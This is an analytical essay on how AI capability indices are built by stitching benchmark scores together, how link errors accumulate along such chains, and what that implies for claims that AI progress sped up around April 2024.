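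Rank correlations are weak evidence for a trend, because a trend depends on the distances between models, which can change while the ranking stays the same. For example, models at 0, 1 and 2 are in the same order as models at 0, 1 and 6. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI over 504 models, but Zhu considers this an easy test to pass. The two scales also use many of the same scores, since Zhu took the benchmark results from Epoch AI's collection.

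The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026 on the full scale and by 1.55 without the six suspect benchmarks. This is encouraging for long trends because it suggests that the overall rise doesn't depend heavily on those benchmarks, although measuring in standard deviations hides any change that stretches the whole scale evenly.

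### Two groups of benchmarks with few links between them

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code to build an index for internal use. The main public description is in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Third-party notes on that system card describe an index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to the notes, the links between the internal and public data are sparse, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

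In the resistor picture, this index is two dense networks joined by a few wires. Adding internal benchmarks lowers the resistance within Anthropic's network but doesn't improve its connection to the other one. The gap between two models with many internal scores can therefore be measured well, but the measured gap between either of them and a model with only public scores depends on the few connecting wires.

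The models that supply those links are probably mostly Claude models, since Anthropic has the most reason to run its own models on the internal benchmarks. If the errors of related models have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, even an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as two independent models. Testing more Claude models would then add little to the connection compared with testing a few models from other developers.

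A trend that spans both groups of tests also depends on the conversion between their scales. If older Claude models are placed mainly by public tests and newer ones mainly by internal tests, an error in that conversion will look like a change in the speed of progress at the point where the data switch. Estimates of the speed of progress within one group are more reliable.

### Rebasing instead of stitching

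An index can also avoid links. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages each model's scores on a current set of benchmarks. Occasionally it replaces some of the benchmarks and issues a new version of the index with new scores, which is called *rebasing*.

Suppose a model scores 95%, 80%, 50% and 15% on four tests, which average to an index of 60. The publisher then replaces the easiest test with a new one on which the model scores 5%. The model's index drops to 37.5, although the model hasn't changed. Numbers from different versions of an index therefore can't go on one chart without further work.

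Within one version of a rebased index, all the models have taken the same tests, so no link error can build up. The index is also easy to explain, because it is an average that anyone can recompute. But it covers only the range of capability its current tests can measure. On a set chosen for the models of 2026, GPT-4 would score close to zero on most tests, and so would much weaker models. Old models may not have been tested on the new set, and Artificial Analysis labels the scores of some models, especially older ones, as estimates.

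On an index that averages percentages, a rise from 50% to 60% on one test adds as much as a rise from 85% to 95%, although the second gain is about three times as large in logits. Progress on a rebased index therefore tends to slow as scores approach 100% and speed up again after the publisher replaces the tests.

To get a long trend from a rebased index, researchers have to join each version to the next through models scored on both. Each join adds an error in distance and an error in the unit, and these errors build up across versions as they do along a chain of benchmarks. The joins could be quite accurate, because a publisher that retests all current models for each new version creates dozens of shared models at once. But those models would have similar capabilities, so they would give a poor estimate of how to convert one version's units into the other's.

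## How far back a stitched series can reach

How much error a stitched series can tolerate depends on the claim we want it to support. A chain with large errors can still show that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but showing that progress has doubled in speed requires much more accurate links. The *reach* of a claim is the number of links, or years, over which the series can support it despite the accumulated error. The calculations below follow the usual statistical rule of trusting a difference when it is at least twice its standard error.

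### The order of old and new models

In the running example, each test is 2 logits harder than the last and a sparse link has a standard error of 0.29 logits, so a link would have to be off by almost seven standard errors to put its two tests in the wrong order. Converting between units can't reverse the order either. A unit ratio compares two spreads, so it is always positive, and an inaccurate ratio stretches or shrinks a step without turning a rise into a fall. Adding rises together always gives a rise, so as long as every link is sound, the order of old and new models stays correct however long the chain is.

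A link between two tests is sound if the models that took both have informative scores on each. If all of those models scored near zero on the newer test, the link could be wrong by more than 2 logits, and one such link could put the two parts of the record in the wrong order.

The result also applies only to models at least a step or so apart. Two models half a logit apart are hard to rank even on the same test, because each score has an error of 0.5 logits.

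The order of models has changed little in real refits. When Epoch AI added models from before 2023 to the ECI, Claude 3 Haiku moved furthest in the ranking, from 97th to 102nd, and the third-largest move was one place. Zhu's ranking was equally stable without the suspect benchmarks.

### The size of total growth

For total growth to be twice its error, the relative error can be at most 50%. Errors in the unit dominate here, and their formula, ρ√((k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k)), is close to ρ√(k/3 − 1/2) for chains of more than a few links. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for k gives

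reach = 3 × (0.25/ρ² + 0.5).

In the sparse case ρ is 0.268, so the reach is 3 × (3.47 + 0.5), or about 12 links. In the dense case ρ is 0.081, so the reach is 3 × (38.2 + 0.5), or about 116 links. Errors in distance hardly change these figures, because after 12 sparse links they amount to 4% of the growth.

### A change of pace

Comparing the oldest step in a chain with the newest takes k − 1 unit conversions, so the error in the logarithm of their ratio is ρ√(k − 1). A doubling of pace is a difference of ln 2, or 0.69, so we need

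2ρ√(k − 1) ≤ 0.69, or k − 1 ≤ (0.35/ρ)².

The limit is 1.7 conversions in the sparse case and 18.3 in the dense case. A doubling is therefore detectable only between neighbouring links in a sparse chain, which are one conversion apart, but across up to 19 links in a dense chain.

Comparing the average pace in the two halves of a chain is easier, because a conversion near either end affects only a few steps. With h steps in each half, the log error is

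ρ√((2h² + 1)/(3h)).

In the sparse case, this is 0.33 for two steps in each half and 0.39 for three. The limit is 0.35, so the reach is four links. In the dense case, the reach is 54 links.

### Systematic error and the reach

A systematic error in the distances has little effect on these claims, because it changes every step by the same proportion. The error would have to be about as large as a whole step to reverse the order of old and new models.

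A systematic error in the unit matters far more. In the earlier example, noisier newer tests made every unit ratio 9% too high. The next table shows each reach with and without that error, combining it with the random error as before.

| Claim | Sparse | Dense | Sparse, unit 9% off | Dense, unit 9% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much newer model is more capable than an old one | any length | any length | any length | any length |
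| Total growth is at least twice its error | 12 links | 116 links | 7 links | 9 links |
| Pace doubled from the first half to the second | 4 links | 54 links | 2 links | 6 links |
| Pace doubled from the first step to the last | 2 links | 19 links | 2 links | 4 links |

Without the systematic error, the dense chain reaches about ten times as far as the sparse one on total growth. With it, they reach nearly the same distance, 9 and 7 links. This error makes old steps look too long, so it would hide a real speed-up. An error that made old steps look too short would create a false speed-up.

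### Where the approximations fail

The formulas assume small errors, and 50% is not small. Taken literally, they imply that growth only twice its error could be close to zero, yet we have just seen that the order of old and new models is reliable however long the series is. The contradiction comes from treating the error as symmetric. Unit errors multiply, so they are lopsided and can make growth look many times too large but never negative.

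If the log errors are normally distributed, a chain of 12 sparse links overstates growth by 23% on average, and a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. For the true growth of 24 logits, the estimate would fall between about 15 and 44 logits two times out of three. We would know that capability had grown a great deal, but have only a rough idea of how much.

Using the exact ρ of 0.32 in the sparse case lowers the reach for total growth from 12 links to 9. If we also count the error in the lengths of the two steps being compared, the sparse chain can't quite detect a doubling even between neighbouring steps. The dense chain loses a smaller share of its reach, which falls from 116 links to 108 for total growth and from 19 to 16 for a doubling between the first and last steps.

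These figures are for single-file chains with independent shared models. Related models shorten the reach. If the six models in each sparse link carried only as much information as three independent ones, the reach for total growth would be five or six links instead of 12. Extra routes between tests lengthen the reach, but mostly by reducing the errors in distance, which matter least here.

### From links to years

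A link covers a certain amount of progress, and how long that progress takes depends on the benchmark's slope. The ECI has recently risen by about 15 points a year. With Epoch AI's slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a step of 2 logits is

2/0.21 = 9.5 points on ARC-AGI, or about 8 months of progress, and

2/0.08 = 25 points on WeirdML, or about 20 months.

| Claim | Sparse, steep tests | Dense, steep tests | Sparse, shallow tests | Dense, shallow tests |
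|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth is at least twice its error | 8 years | 74 years | 20 years | 193 years |
| Pace doubled from the first half to the second | 2.5 years | 34 years | 7 years | 90 years |
| Pace doubled from the first step to the last | 1.3 years | 12 years | 3 years | 32 years |

The longest entries mean only that random error isn't the limit in those cases. No record of language models goes back 74 years. With a 9% systematic error in the unit, the same dense chain of steep tests reaches about 6 years.

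Covering the 48 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 takes five steps on tests as steep as ARC-AGI. Even a sparse chain with the systematic error could show that total growth was well above the chain's error. A sparse chain could not show that the pace doubled somewhere along those five steps, but a dense one could if its unit had no systematic error. The ECI may be closer to the dense case, judging by its refits to random subsets of benchmarks.

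Shallow tests reach back more years with the same number of links because each link covers more progress. However, they need more questions or more consistent setups to keep their errors at the size assumed here.

### Why faster saturation needn't add error

If AI progress speeds up, benchmarks saturate sooner and a record needs more links a year. This raises the error per year but not the error per unit of progress. At 30 points a year, models would cross a step on ARC-AGI in under 4 months instead of 8, and ten logits of progress would take 19 months instead of 38. Each link would still cover 2 logits, so those ten logits would still take five links, and the error in total growth would still be 29% in the sparse case.

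This holds only if each link has as many shared models as before, which would take twice as many tested models a year.

Benchmarks can also saturate quickly because they are narrow. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes scores from 10% to 90%. When narrow tests replace wide ones, the series takes more links to cover the same progress, which increases the error per unit of progress. A benchmark's short life is therefore a problem only if it measured little progress before it saturated.

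### The speed-up of April 2024

The best-known claim about pace from a stitched series is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the models that were the best available at release, letting the data determine the date of the break between them. The break fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. They had set a ratio of 2 as the threshold for detecting an acceleration, so the result fell just short.

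A speed-up ratio of 1.95 is a log difference of 0.67. The record from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covers 24 ECI points, or about two and a half steps on tests as steep as ARC-AGI. If we treat it as two steps with one conversion between them, the standard error of the log ratio, including the errors in the steps, is 0.34 in the sparse case and 0.12 in the dense case. The speed-up is then 2 standard errors from no change in the sparse case and more than 5 in the dense case.

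This comparison is too generous because it assumes we knew in advance where to look for a break. A method that searches for the best break will usually find some change of slope, even in noisy data with a steady trend. Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating models and benchmarks over several years, giving each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and keeping only scores between 5% and 95%. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record.

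A false-positive rate of 38% makes a detection weak evidence. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a detection would multiply the odds that a doubling was real by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study and combining it with other evidence.

In the same simulations, the method detected a real doubling within two to three months at moderate noise levels. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single sharp break in the simulations.

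### Later tests of the same claim

Epoch AI repeated the test on the ECI with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break was again in April 2024. The trend rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Refitting the lines to resampled data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

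The broken line scored better than a single straight line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. It did so in 90% of the resampled data sets on one criterion and in about 80% on the other. This is better evidence for some speed-up than Ho and colleagues' first result, because the interval excludes a ratio of 1. But resampling can't reveal an error in the unit that affects every sample, and Epoch AI didn't compare the broken line with a smooth curve.

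The early part of this record also looks less steady than a single line suggests. The next table splits it at two models that held the top score when they were released.

| Period | Best model at start and end | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM (109.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 16.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 4.2 | 3 |
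| June 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 24.0 | 17 |

On these numbers, the rate of 8.3 points a year before the break is an average over a fast period and a slow one. The change in 2024 could then be partly a return to an earlier speed after the slow year that followed GPT-4.

Much of this depends on GPT-4's score. If its true score were 119.4 instead of 125.8, progress before 2024 would have been steady at 8.3 points a year across both early periods, rather than fast and then slow. GPT-4's 90% interval in that edition was 114.6 to 132.7, which includes 119.4. The September 2026 edition narrowed the interval to 120.8–130.1, which just excludes it.

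Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight kinds of trend predicted later models on four measures. Three of the measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index built from several mathematics tests. The best fit for these three used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

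By September 2026, the ECI trend lines rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already nearly 5 points above the other one. This jump may explain why the earlier fits put the break in April. Those fits required the two lines to meet, so the second line had to start rising early to reach the higher level.

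### Whether METR's time horizons confirm it

METR's time horizons also seem to have grown faster from 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from about seven months to about four. That would make growth 1.75 times as fast, close to their own estimate of 1.95. When Epoch AI applied its broken-line method to the time horizons, it found that growth became only 1.4 times as fast, with the break in October 2024 instead of April.

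The two measures might share errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The many new benchmarks that appeared in 2024 and 2025 concentrated on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. As these benchmarks enter the ECI, what it measures as "general capability" shifts towards those skills, and the models that have them seem to rise faster.

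Errors in the slopes can cause a similar problem, because a fit that underestimates the slopes of steeper new tests overstates recent progress. For steady progress to appear as a ratio of 1.95 this way, the fit would have to underestimate the new tests' slopes by the same factor relative to the old ones. That is possible in a sparse record, but it is a large error. If the fit underestimated them by a factor of 1.4 instead, a real speed-up of about 1.4 would remain.

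METR's measure is also stitched together, from a collection of very short software tasks and collections of longer ones. If models' success rates differ more sharply from one another on the longer tasks, steady improvement will look faster once models move on to them. That move came at about the same time as the ECI's switch from older benchmarks to newer ones, so both measures could bend together without any change in the pace of progress.

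WeirdML V2, the fourth measure in the April 2026 report, is a useful check on this objection because it covers the period with a single test and needs no links. A single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration, as we would expect if the joins had created the speed-up elsewhere. But Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The test also has only about one year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

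Together, the tests make some speed-up likely in mathematics and coding, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models hardest. They are weaker evidence that the rate of progress doubled, and weaker still that AI capability in general sped up. The ratio of the new rate to the old could plausibly be 1.3 or 3, and part of the apparent speed-up may come from the tests.

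### Extending the record before 2023

An appendix to Ho and colleagues' paper adds back the sparse scores from 2019 to 2022 that their main analysis leaves out. With these included, the frontier rose by 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55, and the method detected a possible speed-up of about 1.7 in mid-2024.

The 95% interval for the slower rate, 0.37 to 0.46, is less than half as wide as the main analysis's, 0.45 to 0.67. A longer period lets us estimate a line's slope more precisely if we take every point's position as given. But the interval measures only how well the line fits those points and leaves out any error in the links that put GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same scale, so a narrower interval doesn't mean that the longer record is more accurate.

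The choice of starting date also changes forecasts. Extending the main trend for three years gives a capability of about 4.5 units, and extending the longer trend gives about 3.8. The difference of 0.7 units is more than a year of progress at the faster rate.

| Model | Estimated capability | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of GPT-3 | 1.01 | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.62 | 0.61 |
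| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | 2.61 | 0.99 |

On this scale, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later gain less because developers released many strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which spread the gain over smaller steps. They also warn that the estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

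The running example supports that warning because it compares gains at the oldest and newest ends of a chain. Claims of this kind have the shortest reach, and the links at the old end have the fewest shared models. If the old end's unit were too small by a factor of 1.6, the two gains would be equal. In the sparse case, the typical error in the unit is a factor of 1.5 after two conversions. We can be confident that GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3, but we can't tell from the table which of the two gains was larger.

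Epoch AI's own extension of the ECI also has little data on older models. To include them, Epoch accepted some models with only three scores, although every model at the frontier had at least four. It found only two suitable data points from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021.

The intervals for the earliest models are very wide and extend mostly below the estimates. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, has an estimate of 104.0 and a 90% interval from 82.3 to 109.5. The interval for OPT-1.3B, a small model, runs from 10 to 119, which is wider than the gap between Gopher and Claude Fable 5.2. If Gopher were at the bottom of its interval, the gain from Gopher to GPT-4 would be 43 points, about twice the published 22.

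The early part of either series is therefore best read as a ranking of models with rough distances between them. It shows that models improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, but not whether they improved faster or slower than models do today.

### Where a chain stops

A stitched series becomes less accurate gradually as its chain gets longer, but a missing link ends the chain altogether. In the resistor picture, a weak link is a large resistance, while a missing link is a cut wire that better data elsewhere in the network can't repair.

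The simplest gap occurs when two neighbouring tests share no models and no chain of other tests connects them. The fit may still produce numbers for both sides, but the scores don't determine the distance between them. The penalty on large values in Ho and colleagues' fit, or the prior in the Bayesian one, sets that distance instead. The result can look like an ordinary trend, so a record should show how many informative models support each link.

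Shared models that score near zero leave nearly the same gap as having no shared models. In Epoch AI's scores up to September 2025, twelve results on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 come from models released in 2024. Eleven of them are 2% or lower, and five of those round to 0%. The twelfth, from o1, is 9%. A score of 2% has a logit of −3.9, while a score of zero, which Epoch AI trims to 0.1%, has a logit of −6.9. Solving a few more problems can therefore raise a model's score by 3 logits, or one and a half steps of the running example. The twelve models count as shared, but they give little information about how much harder FrontierMath is than the tests before it.

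Withdrawn models can also stop a chain, and some of the earliest models were never available. Epoch AI lists Gopher, GLaM, Chinchilla, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG, all from 2021 and 2022, as unreleased. Their only scores are those their developers published on the tests of the time, so researchers can't use these models to add new links. Researchers can extend this part of the record only with open-weight models from the same years, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which were much weaker than the frontier.

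A chain can also end without an obvious break when a test changes format but keeps its name. A version with different questions, more attempts or better tools is a new test and needs its own link to the old one. If no model has taken both versions under known conditions, joining their scores into one line assumes the change made no difference.

Many recent benchmarks require a model to use software tools over dozens of steps. Language models from 2021 could only continue text, so a score of zero for one of them would mostly reflect the format of the test.
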